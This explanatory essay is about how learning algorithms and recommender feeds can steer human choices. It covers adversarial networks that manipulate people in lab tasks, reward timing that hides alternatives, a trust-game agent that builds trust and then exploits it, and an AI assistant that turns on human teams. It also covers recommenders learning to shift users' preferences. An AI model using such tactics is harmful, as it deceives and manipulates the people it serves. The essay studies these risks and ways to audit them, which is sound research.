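where β is choice sensitivity. At β = 0 the learner picks at random, and at high β it nearly always picks the option with the higher value. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* uses this form for animals choosing between levers. *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning* models people in much the same way as they win or lose a euro, with an extra term for their tendency to repeat the last choice.

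Suppose α is 0.2, β is 5 and both values start at 0, so the learner chooses each option half the time. Three rewards in a row on option A raise its value to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. The probability of choosing A next is

1 / (1 + e^(−5 × 0.488)) ≈ 0.92

so three rewards have moved the learner from 50 to 92 per cent. The effect fades more slowly than it builds. After five unrewarded choices of A, its value is still 0.16, and the learner chooses A 69 per cent of the time. Someone handing out a limited number of rewards can therefore spend a few early and hold the rest back.

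The update applies only to the option the learner chose. If the learner picked A when B would have given a reward, V_B does not change. The steering methods below depend heavily on this limitation.

However, the simple rule gets extinction wrong. After constant reward, V is close to 1, and after a reward on every fourth choice it hovers around 0.25. When the rewards stop, both values shrink by a fifth with each unrewarded choice, so the formula predicts that the constantly rewarded learner will persist longer. In real animals, the intermittently rewarded learner persists longer. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a more elaborate model that produces this effect because it also tracks the time since the last reward. A designer who assumes that people follow the simple rule will sometimes misjudge them.

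### From predicting choices to producing them

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) asked which rewards would produce a desired pattern of choices. In their task, a person chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice only whether the chosen option gave a reward. The designer wants the person to choose one particular option, the target, as often as possible.

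Dan and Loewenstein required the designer to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. Without this limit, the designer would reward every choice of the target and never reward the other option. The designer controls only the timing of the rewards, which can be arranged in advance in about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways. Because the totals are equal, any preference for the target has to come from the timing.

Dan and Loewenstein tried several schedules on a simulated learner that followed a version of the formula known as Q-learning. An intuitive schedule, with the target's rewards first and the other option's last, led it to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for this learner reached 64 per cent, and a deep network that chose each reward in response to the learner's earlier choices reached 70 per cent. When they optimised for a different theory of learning, which was the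 wrong model for this learner, the fixed and adaptive schedules reached only 53 and 52 per cent, less than the intuitive schedule.

### A network that learns to steer people

Nobody has an exact formula for how people choose, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained one network to imitate people and a second to exploit the first. Their method, described in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, has three stages.

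1. They train a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of past events from one step to the next, to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. This is the "learner model".
2. They freeze the learner model and train the second network, the "adversary", on it by reinforcement learning. For the two-option task, the adversary receives the learner model's running summary, the turn number and the count of rewards already used. It then decides which options will pay on the next turn, and it scores a point whenever the learner model picks the target.
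3. Real people take over the choosing. The learner model now only follows along and updates its summary of each person, and the adversary uses that summary to set the next reward.

The second stage needs a simulated person because the adversary learns by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, which would be too slow and expensive with real people. The model of a person can be very small. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* reports that the best-performing models had ten processing cells for the two-option task, eight for a test of self-control and three for a trust game.

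The two-option choice task was Dan and Loewenstein's, with 25 rewards on each option. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 484 people who had played without an adversary, then tested the adversary on 157 others recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They chose the target option 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that equal rewards would suggest.

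In simulations, the adversary usually starts with a run of rewards on the target. Once the learner model is very likely to choose the target again, the adversary assigns rewards to the other option. The person presses the target button, sees its result, and never finds out that the other button would have given a reward too. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the unwanted rewards. In the example with the formula, a learner who chooses A 92 per cent of the time would miss a reward on B 92 per cent of the time.

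Meanwhile, the adversary rewards the target less often, which saves rewards for later and hardly weakens the preference. If the learner model switches to the other option, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often. One simulated player tended to try the other option, get nothing and return to the target on the next turn. The adversary learned to place a reward on the other option for that turn, when the player was unlikely to choose it.

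The network learned these tactics without anyone programming them. It gradually made rewards less frequent, much as Skinner did with his pigeons, because doing so kept its score high.

The tactics did not transfer well between the two kinds of learner. An adversary trained on the human data got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target only 55 per cent of the time, and one trained on Q-learners managed 58 per cent against the model of human players. The human-trained adversary also did somewhat worse with people (70 per cent) than against its own learner model (76 per cent), perhaps because the two groups of people differed, or because the model had been trained only on ordinary play and the adversary pushed it into situations it had no data on. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest collecting data from the manipulated players, retraining on it and repeating, which a company with millions of users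 could do far more easily than a laboratory.

In the go/no-go task, which tests self-control, people see a series of 350 shapes. They must press the space bar for the "go" shape, which appears 90 per cent of the time, and hold back for the "no-go" shape. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It received no information about the person, so everyone faced the same strategy. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139, leaving out anyone who made 32 or more errors. People made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

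The adversarial network moved no-go shapes towards the end, when people are more likely to slip, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have made people more careful. Two extra mistakes in 350 is a small effect. This is not conditioning, because the network did not control any rewards. It is still relevant to ranking, because the network changed people's behaviour just by rearranging a fixed set of items.

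In the trust game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, returning 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing against random repayments. On average, these people invested more after a generous repayment.

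They then trained two adversaries that differed only in their objective. They trained the first to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It made large repayments at the start, cut them sharply once the investor trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee repaying at random.

The second adversary, tested on 155 people, was trained to make both sides finish with equal earnings. If the investor sends x units, both sides earn the same in that round when the trustee returns 2x − 10. On an investment of 10, for example, the trustee receives 30 and returns 10, leaving each side with 20. If the investor sends less than 5, 2x − 10 is negative, so no repayment can make the round fair. The adversary therefore repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage larger investments, which allowed it to equalize earnings later. The final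 gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments. Both adversaries learned to build trust, and whether people gained or lost from it depended only on the adversary's objective.

Later work supports the idea of learning the model of people from data. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant behaved well towards human teams for ten rounds, then tried to harm their decisions for the next fifteen. The attack on 12 teams used a hand-built psychological model, and the drop in their scores could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The attack on the other 13 used a model learned from data, and their scores fell significantly, by more than the first group's. With so few teams, this is only modest evidence that learned models work better.

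### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein also announced a contest in their paper. Researchers could enter schedules fixed in advance or programs that responded to each person's choices. The organisers tried the entries on 3,521 people through Mechanical Turk, with each person facing one entry. As results came in, they assigned more people to the entries that were doing well.

The entry with the strongest effect was RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"), a hand-written rule that used no neural network. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. In *Behind RaCaS*, Shani-Narkiss recalls that when he and Amsalem tested fixed schedules on colleagues, the colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the two decided to give people a pattern to work out.

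At first, the program rewards every second press of the target button. Later it rewards every third press, then every fourth and every fifth, and towards the end the gaps shorten again. Pressing the other button interrupts the pattern, which starts again once the person has settled back on the target. After ten unrewarded presses in a row, the program returns to an easier pattern. It makes rewards available on the other button only when the target is also about to give one, or in the last part of the session, when it has to use up the remaining rewards.

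The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The organisers tested two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4 and 69.2 per cent, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. Both versions beat the best fixed schedule by roughly five percentage points. The effect is 1.16 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

The preference cost people a little money. RaCaS players who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. As a group, RaCaS players earned about what they would have by pressing at random, even though they were trying to earn as much as possible.

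The experiment doesn't quite establish Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' conclusion that people are drawn to regularity for its own sake, because RaCaS combined a pattern on the target button with hidden rewards on the other. The less often people tried the other button, the easier it was to hide its rewards. When they did try it, they often found nothing, so the target was the better choice on the evidence they had. A version with the hiding but without the pattern would have helped to separate the two effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a liking for predictability from a sense of control or an aversion to risk.

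Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the organisers found a schedule built on a psychological model called CATIE significantly outperformed schedules built on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE combines several tendencies, including following recent trends, repeating past choices and exploring. The organisers' comparison seems to cover only schedules fixed in advance, so it may not conflict with the success of RaCaS. CATIE's margin over the best intuitive design was small. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem's own fixed schedule reached about 64 per cent, not significantly below the winner.

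### What the task required

A few lines of rules and a deep network trained by reinforcement learning had almost the same effect on the same task, 69.8 and 70 per cent respectively. They were tested on different groups of people and never compared directly, so the similarity may be partly luck. But steering people in this task clearly required neither general intelligence nor deep learning, so Tennenbaum's premise that quite primitive devices can manipulate people holds at least here.

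Deep learning still matters because it replaces the designer's insight with data. RaCaS began when two researchers noticed what their colleagues said and guessed why. The rule is simple, but writing it took a good understanding of people, and it applies to only one task. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same procedure on three quite different tasks, with no theory of why people make mistakes with the space bar or trust a generous partner. Steering people would remain a lot of work if it needed a new clever idea for every group of users and every product. A method that finds the weak points by itself can run wherever there are enough records of people's behaviour.

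The procedure still depends on the quality of those records. Adversaries transferred poorly between human players and Q-learners, which suggests that an adversary trained on the wrong population could have very little effect.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Each person made 100 choices for about a cent each, so they had little reason to look for something better, and they had no prior reason to prefer either button. In ordinary choices people already have preferences, and under the formula these can outweigh the rewards. Suppose a person values the other option at 2, twice the reward on offer. Even an endless run of rewards can raise the target's value only to 1, and with β at 5 the person would still choose the target less than 1 per cent of the time. Clever timing alone would not change this, though larger rewards might.

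The designer also controlled every reward. Burning rewards worked only because the players could not see what the other button would have given them. On a social network, many rewards, such as likes, come from other users, and the company controls only who sees a post.

One rule in the laboratory tasks required rewards to be spread evenly between the behaviour the algorithm was encouraging and the alternative. This made steering harder than it often is in practice, because a company can usually reward only the behaviour it wants, as an airline does with frequent flyers. The tasks are therefore good evidence of what the timing of rewards can do, but we can learn little from them about how much influence a company could have without this rule.

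The figures of around 70 per cent also describe what people did while the schedule was running. The researchers didn't report checking a week later which button people preferred. *Rooted in Choice*, an account of research on people's individual leanings towards one of two options, reports that those leanings stayed stable for many months and that feedback shifted them only temporarily. This is a reason to doubt that the schedule's effect would last. Skinner's evidence of lasting effects comes from animals with much longer training. A product that people use every day for years is closer to that training than 100 presses are, but so far the case that its effects would last rests on this similarity.

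Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that RaCaS may work less well outside the laboratory, and they cite an estimate that nudges, small changes in how choices appear, have almost no effect on average. But they treat 69.8 per cent as a lower bound on what such a program could achieve, because many of their design decisions were arbitrary. That lower bound is reasonable for the two-button task, but it doesn't follow for any other setting, where the effect could easily be close to zero.

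### Detecting a steering schedule

If a company used such a schedule, its users would have trouble noticing, because each reward looks ordinary and the manipulation is in the timing. In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to detect the manipulation from records of behaviour in the two-option and go/no-go tasks.

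Researchers fit a recurrent network with only four units to people's choices. The network is small enough that they can calculate an attractor, the point where the predicted preference would settle if the same event happened over and over, such as choosing one option and getting nothing. In the two-option task, the attractor for unrewarded choices moved from log-odds of −0.24 under ordinary rewards (choosing the option about 44 per cent of the time) to +1.11 under an adversary (about 75 per cent). Repeated disappointment normally leaves people slightly inclined to abandon an option, but under the adversary they tended to stay with it.

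The proposed audit fits the small network to each user's records, calculates this attractor, and flags users whose attractor falls outside the range found in people nobody is steering. That range is easy to get from a control group in a laboratory, but a platform whose software ranks everything its users see may have no unsteered users to measure. An unusual attractor could also have an innocent cause, such as a product that happens to reward its users irregularly.

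George and colleagues also report that a person's attractor before any manipulation predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The people who resisted, about 36 per cent, had started out nearly indifferent between the options. If susceptibility here means the change from the starting point, part of the correlation is automatic, because people who start lower have further to rise. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to the −1 that would appear if everyone ended up in about the same place. If the prediction holds up, it could help auditors protect vulnerable users or help manipulators find them. The company that runs the schedule could do either more easily than an outside auditor, because it already has the records.

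## When a recommender system gains by changing its users

In the button-pressing experiments, researchers rewarded the network for producing the behaviour they wanted. A company that runs a feed usually rewards its system only for engagement. Whether it learns to change users then depends largely on whether training counts what they do on later visits as well as their immediate response.

### How a feed ranks posts and learns from the results

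Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophy paper on feeds and authenticity, and Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *xMTF*, an engineering paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describe feeds that work in much the same way:

1. A fast, rough filter cuts the available posts, possibly millions, to a few hundred candidates. Brown's version first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules.
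2. Neural networks predict how the user would respond to each candidate, such as the probability of a like or the expected watch time.
3. A formula combines the predictions into one score per post.
4. The system displays the posts with the highest scores, sometimes after small adjustments, such as spreading out posts by the same author.

The platform then logs what the user did with each post and retrains the networks on the logs. The logs cover only posts the system showed, so the networks learn little about posts it never recommends.

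Brown quotes a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, who study recommender systems:

value = P(like) + 3 P(comment) + 10 P(share) + 4 (expected viewing time) − 6 P(fake account) − 7 P(low-quality news) − 10 P(clickbait)

Suppose a recommender system scores posts by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a weight, which is 1 for a like, 10 for a share and −10 for clickbait. Two posts differ only in their chances of being liked and shared. The first has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a share, which add 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to its score. The second has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a share, which add 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks higher. If the system also judges the second post 2 per cent likely to be clickbait, that post loses 0.2 and drops below the first. People choose the weights, so the platform's priorities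 are set partly by the formula and partly by the networks that estimate the probabilities.

The social network X released code for its feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the ranking network uses the transformer architecture of Grok-1, a language model. X's documentation says that candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the platform. The transformer predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and a weighted combination of these probabilities gives the post's final score. Although its design comes from a general-purpose model, the system is narrow because it only ranks posts. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts that the release makes the feed much more transparent, because X published only part of the code.

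### What a system trained on the next click can learn

The simplest training objective counts only the immediate response to each post. Suppose people who have watched a few chess videos become much more likely to click on others. The network can learn this pattern because the user's history is one of its inputs, but the objective doesn't count the later clicks as a benefit of showing the first chess video. If that video has a 2 per cent chance of a click and a cat video has a 6 per cent chance, the system ranks the cat video first, no matter how many later clicks the chess video would have led to.

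Such a system can still cause a preference shift, a change in what users want caused by what it showed them. A user who clicks on two chess videos gets more of them and may come to like chess more. The next round of training then uses a log full of chess. The change is a side effect, because the system would have picked the same videos even if they had no effect on the user's tastes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that after several such rounds, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

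Short-sighted training therefore removes a reason to change users, but it doesn't give the system any reason to leave their tastes alone.

### Why long-horizon training rewards preference shifts

Long-horizon training scores a system on rewards summed over many future interactions. Suppose a video service can show a user either varied content, which earns 5 minutes of watching on every visit, or niche content, which earns only 3 minutes on the first visit but changes the user's tastes so that every later visit earns 8. A system that counts only the next visit shows varied content.

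Now let γ, as before, set how much later visits count. Varied content is worth

5 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5 / (1 − γ)

and niche content is worth

3 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 3 + 8γ / (1 − γ)

Niche content wins when

3 + 8γ / (1 − γ) > 5 / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ, which is positive, gives 3 − 3γ + 8γ > 5. This simplifies to 5γ > 2, or γ > 0.4. At γ = 0.9, varied content is worth 50 minutes and niche content 75. The objective is watch time in both cases, and only the weight on later visits differs.

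The example assumes that the change always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability p, and that the system goes back to varied content when it fails. The first visit still costs 2 minutes, but the expected gain on each later visit is now 3p minutes, and the threshold becomes

γ > 2 / (2 + 3p)

γ must exceed 0.87 if one user in ten changes, and 0.985 if one in a hundred does. Users may also leave. If the change always works on those who stay but a quarter of users dislike the niche content and never return, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. If more than three-eighths leave, niche content is the worse choice at every value of γ. The incentive to change users therefore depends on how easily they change, how long they stay and how heavily the objective weights future rewards.

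Changed users might be worth more to a platform for several reasons. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Predictable users are also easier to satisfy. The usual engagement measures don't penalize the change itself, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

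### Simulations of users whose tastes can change

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a reinforcement-learning system would find such a strategy. They built a small political feed with three sources (left-wing, centrist and right-wing) and gave each simulated user a probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, started at 40 per cent for left-wing posts and 10 per cent for each of the other two types. They trained the system on five users, with 30 recommendations per session and a reward for each click.

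Whenever the system showed simulated users a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarization, but they describe the rule as greatly simplified.

With left-wing users, the learned strategy had three phases. For about the first quarter of the session, the system mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It matched the centrist's tastes, because the rule gave it no way to polarize a centrist. It also used the strategy on users who were not included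 in its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". As in the worked example, the system gives up some reward at first, here by showing right-wing posts, to get more later. It could learn this strategy only because the polarization rule made the later gain larger than the early loss. The simulation shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can discover and exploit a weakness in its users without anyone pointing it out. It doesn't show that real users have this weakness, or that the weakness is strong enough to exploit. Kasirzadeh and Evans also used a simple learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, and a deep network with limited data might miss it.

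A much simpler policy got a similar number of clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system kept converging on tampering when an alternative was available. The result is also mildly reassuring, since a company that ruled out tampering might lose little. But the random phase also polarizes users a bit by chance, so the comparison doesn't measure how many clicks a system would get if it left users unchanged.

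Carroll and colleagues modelled people differently, representing a taste as a direction on a circle. All their simulated users started near the same point. Users chose items that matched their tastes, with some randomness, and gradually moved towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The assumption that tastes move this way comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users more predictable when their tastes were near either of two points on the circle, so that a system could earn more engagement by moving users there.

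The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement, another to maximise long-run engagement, and a third with a long-run objective that also penalised preference shifts. They then valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
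|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned the most engagement, but it did so with items that its users would at first have valued at close to zero. The short-sighted system pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. This fits the chess example, in which a system changes its users without being rewarded for doing so.

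The penalty reversed most of this, but it also cut engagement by about 30 per cent, to below the short-sighted system's level. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would agree. The penalised system's high scores in the last two columns are partly automatic, because its training rewarded exactly those measures.

A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. They then used it to predict what a new recommender would do to its users before it was deployed. The predictions ranked the long-horizon systems in the right order but made the harmful one look better than it was. On the sum of the three measures, an unpenalised system trained inside the learned model had an estimated score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36. An auditor who relied on such a model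 could correctly identify the worse of two systems but badly underestimate how much it would change its users.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like this. Both simulations therefore demonstrate a possible mechanism, but neither gives a reason to expect shifts of any particular size in real people.

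### How selection between versions can restore the incentive

A company might try to avoid the problem by training only on immediate responses. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that this can fail. They point out that a system can predict people more accurately either by making better predictions or by making people easier to predict. A University of Cambridge reading-group abstract, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, illustrates the second with a program that predicts when someone wants coffee. The program learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, then wakes them up when they try to sleep in.

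Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" when some behaviour would improve a system's score. It is "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive were not there, even with plenty of training, and "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour. It is "pursued" only if the system carries out the behaviour. Short-sighted training is meant to keep the incentive to change people "hidden".

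Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises the learner's score by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round should always defect, and the learners they trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Large populations now often learned to cooperate, although each learner's own training still ignored the future. A learner that had happened to cooperate was collecting the benefit of its earlier choice when the outer loop compared scores, so the loop was more likely to copy it. Even without an outer loop, a standard learning method that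 ignored future rewards mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs when given a particular starting point.

The same paper simulates a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increased that user type's interest in its topic. Users also became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. A small network learned to predict which article a user would click on, and the outer loop selected among 20 such networks for accuracy.

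With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. The extra change appeared only in networks that were more than 60 per cent accurate, perhaps because less accurate ones could not take advantage of it. The simulated users would have changed under any feed, so the relevant measure is how much change the outer loop added. The effect also appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than individual interests did, so it may come more from driving some users away than from changing the interests of the rest.

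Repeated A/B tests could work in a similar way, though Krueger and colleagues don't discuss them. Suppose a company trains two versions of a feed on immediate clicks, gives each its own group of users for three months, and keeps the one with more watch time at the end. If one version happened to make its users easier to engage, it has an advantage, and the company will build the next version on it. The former industry insider described this kind of selection in the 2022 series on LessWrong. It can favour changing users even when no individual network has been trained to do so.

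A/B testing is only partly comparable to the outer loop in the simulation. Engineers test relatively few versions, often for too short a time for tastes to change. An A/B test also selects among designs that people have already thought of, while the outer loop directly copied the networks' internal weights many times. A/B testing would probably produce a slow drift towards versions that change users profitably, but it is much less likely to produce a strategy as elaborate as the three-phase one.

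Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy. They kept moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so any later benefit from a learner's actions in one copy went to the learner that replaced it. This largely removed the unwanted behaviour in the simple game but not in the news feed. A company could do the equivalent by often reassigning users between versions, though this would also make any long-term effect, good or bad, harder to measure.

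### What deployed systems have learned

Long-horizon objectives are in commercial use. Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning to help set how its feed combines predictions, aiming to increase long-term rewards such as total watch time. Cao and colleagues report that the system serves more than 100 million users.

Its design leaves less room for tampering than the simulations do. The system doesn't pick videos directly, and its designers trained it so that a higher prediction for any response, such as a click or a like, should not lower a video's score. A video that is less likely than another to get every kind of response should therefore not outrank it. That blocks the simplest version of the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the system showed people posts they were unlikely to click on. The formula for the long-term reward also counts only what happens before the user leaves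 the app, so tastes have little time to change. The system could still learn to favour, say, videos that provoke comments over videos that people like, and this might change users over time.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify uses a much longer horizon, recommending podcasts that listeners will return to over the following 60 days. Waiting two months for each result would be too slow, so a statistical model updates its estimate of a show's long-term value every day as listening data come in. The method is now part of a system that serves hundreds of millions of people.

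This objective rewards any show that turns casual listeners into regular ones, whether it matched a taste they already had or created a new one. But the method compares shows and doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations for each listener, so it could favour podcasts that change people even if it never learned to use one recommendation to prepare a listener for a later one. A person who finds a podcast they love would look the same in the data as one who has acquired a habit they regret.

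Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for whether a recommender system has learned a strategy of changing its users, since neither a long-horizon objective nor a measured change in users is enough to show this. The test compares the system with one trained the same way in a hypothetical world where recommendations have no effect on users' later preferences. If both systems would make the same recommendations in every situation, any change in the real users is a side effect. If some recommendations would differ, the original system makes those because of their effect on users.

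Nobody can hold real users' tastes fixed, but a company could train one system on simulated users whose tastes respond to recommendations and another on simulated users whose tastes don't, then compare them. The result would depend on the quality of the simulation, and the learned model in Carroll and colleagues' experiment underestimated the damage. A company could also look for unprofitable recommendations that increase profit later, but feeds routinely show people unlikely items to learn about their tastes, which can produce the same pattern.

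None of these papers reports such a test on a deployed recommender. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll still asks whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people and whether real systems will act on the incentive. Without a demonstrated case, the argument that commercial feeds learn to manipulate users rests on theory and simulation. But the lack of such a case is weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training and the companies have little reason to publish such a finding.

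Some researchers are trying to shift users' preferences on purpose. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes a field called proactive recommendation, which guides users towards chosen items or topics while trying to keep them satisfied. Suggested uses include widening people's interests and placing advertisements. *ProRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for this and reports better results than earlier methods on three datasets, including for target items that users seemed unlikely to want. These results don't establish that real people would change their minds. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), simulated a more political version, with rewards designed to encourage the manipulation of users' beliefs. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that this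 is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

### Which preference changes are illegitimate

Books, friends and teachers also change what people want, and a feed that never did so would be a poor one. Any rule against harmful preference shifts therefore needs a way to distinguish them from harmless ones. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, users' starting tastes and their tastes after a random feed. They treat a large departure from these baselines as a reason to investigate, and accept that the method will sometimes flag harmless changes.

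Neither baseline is satisfactory on its own. Under the first, all learning is suspect. Carroll and colleagues call the second "natural", but a random feed reflects whatever people upload, so on a platform full of conspiracy videos, a growing interest in conspiracies would count as natural. Someone who learned Spanish on the same platform would depart from both baselines and welcome the change.

Another proposal is to model a user's tastes early on and reward the system for the engagement that this model predicts, so that later changes in the real user don't affect the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change on their own. If a user became interested in politics after an election, a system tied to the old model would keep making recommendations based on the user's earlier tastes. Updating the model from the user's behaviour would solve this, but it would again reward the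 system for changing that behaviour.

Ashton and Franklin argue that separating welcome changes from unwelcome ones requires knowing what users think of their own preferences, which they call meta-preferences, and that causal analysis alone is not enough. A person may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. People also have preferences about how they change. Many would be happy to acquire a taste for opera by exploring it, but not because a company had secretly arranged their feed to produce that taste. On this view, a recommender that helped someone who wished they liked mushrooms to like them would benefit them, even though it changed their tastes on purpose.

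This is a better standard than keeping tastes fixed, but clicks provide little of the information needed to apply it. Brown makes the point using philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are for things, and second-order desires, which are about what desires to have. Someone who happily watches gossip videos for an hour and someone who watches them while wishing to stop can leave identical logs. Brown therefore wants users to be able to control their feeds and see why items were recommended. Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are, though unexplained ones may mislead them.

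The obvious way to get the missing information is to ask users. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) gives some reason to think that their answers would be useful. In data from the film site MovieLens, people predicted their own ratings of films they had not yet seen more accurately than recommender systems did. However, a forecast of enjoyment is still a first-order preference, because someone can correctly predict that they will enjoy a film they would rather not want to watch. The paper also cites earlier findings that people shift their ratings towards a predicted rating they have been shown, so a platform would have to ask before displaying its prediction.

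Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before recommending something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They admit that this would not end manipulation. A system that has to respect a user's meta-preferences could gain by changing those too, and then change the user's tastes with permission. This should be harder because meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary ones, but Ashton and Franklin say it is unknown how much harder.

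## What engagement-trained feeds do to habits

If feeds change people, the change should appear first in their habits, because companies train feeds to increase how long people spend on them and how often they come back. Companies test this constantly on millions of users, and a few publish the results.

### The companies' own experiments

The Kuaishou system described earlier counts only what happens before a user closes the app. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes another model from the same company, which estimates the future value of each pairing of a viewer with a creator across visits that may be far apart. Separate networks predict the clicks, longer views, follows and paid gifts each pairing will produce. The system then moves the creator's posts up or down in that viewer's feed.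 The stated aim is to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" of viewer and creator. This long-horizon training covers a period in which a viewer could easily become attached to a creator they would otherwise have forgotten.

In November and December 2024 Kuaishou used the model for 20 per cent of its short-video users. Their watch time rose by 0.131 per cent, or about nine seconds a day for someone who watches two hours daily. Weekly retention, the proportion of users who return each week, rose by 0.021 per cent. Li and colleagues write that even a 0.02 per cent gain in retention is highly significant at Kuaishou's scale and reflects millions of additional active users. The gain may well be worth money, but it can't be millions of people, since 0.021 per cent of a billion is 210,000.

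Before the live test, the researchers had tried the model on simulated users built from Kuaishou's records, where it produced more than six times the watch time of a standard ranking model. In the live test, the gain was only about a tenth of a per cent. The live feed was probably harder to beat than the standard model, which would explain some of the difference. The gap is still a reason for caution about the simulations of user tampering, whose users may also be much easier to influence than real people.

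The same model had a much larger effect on spending. On the live-stream feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's app for markets outside China, viewers can buy virtual gifts for the people they watch. Over four months in 2024 the model raised revenue by 38.64 per cent, though the number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.37 per cent. If gifts account for most of the revenue, each sender spent roughly 30 per cent more. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 60 per cent. Gifts are rare, appearing in about one in 10,000 of the model's training examples, so an average over all users can hide a large change in a few of them.

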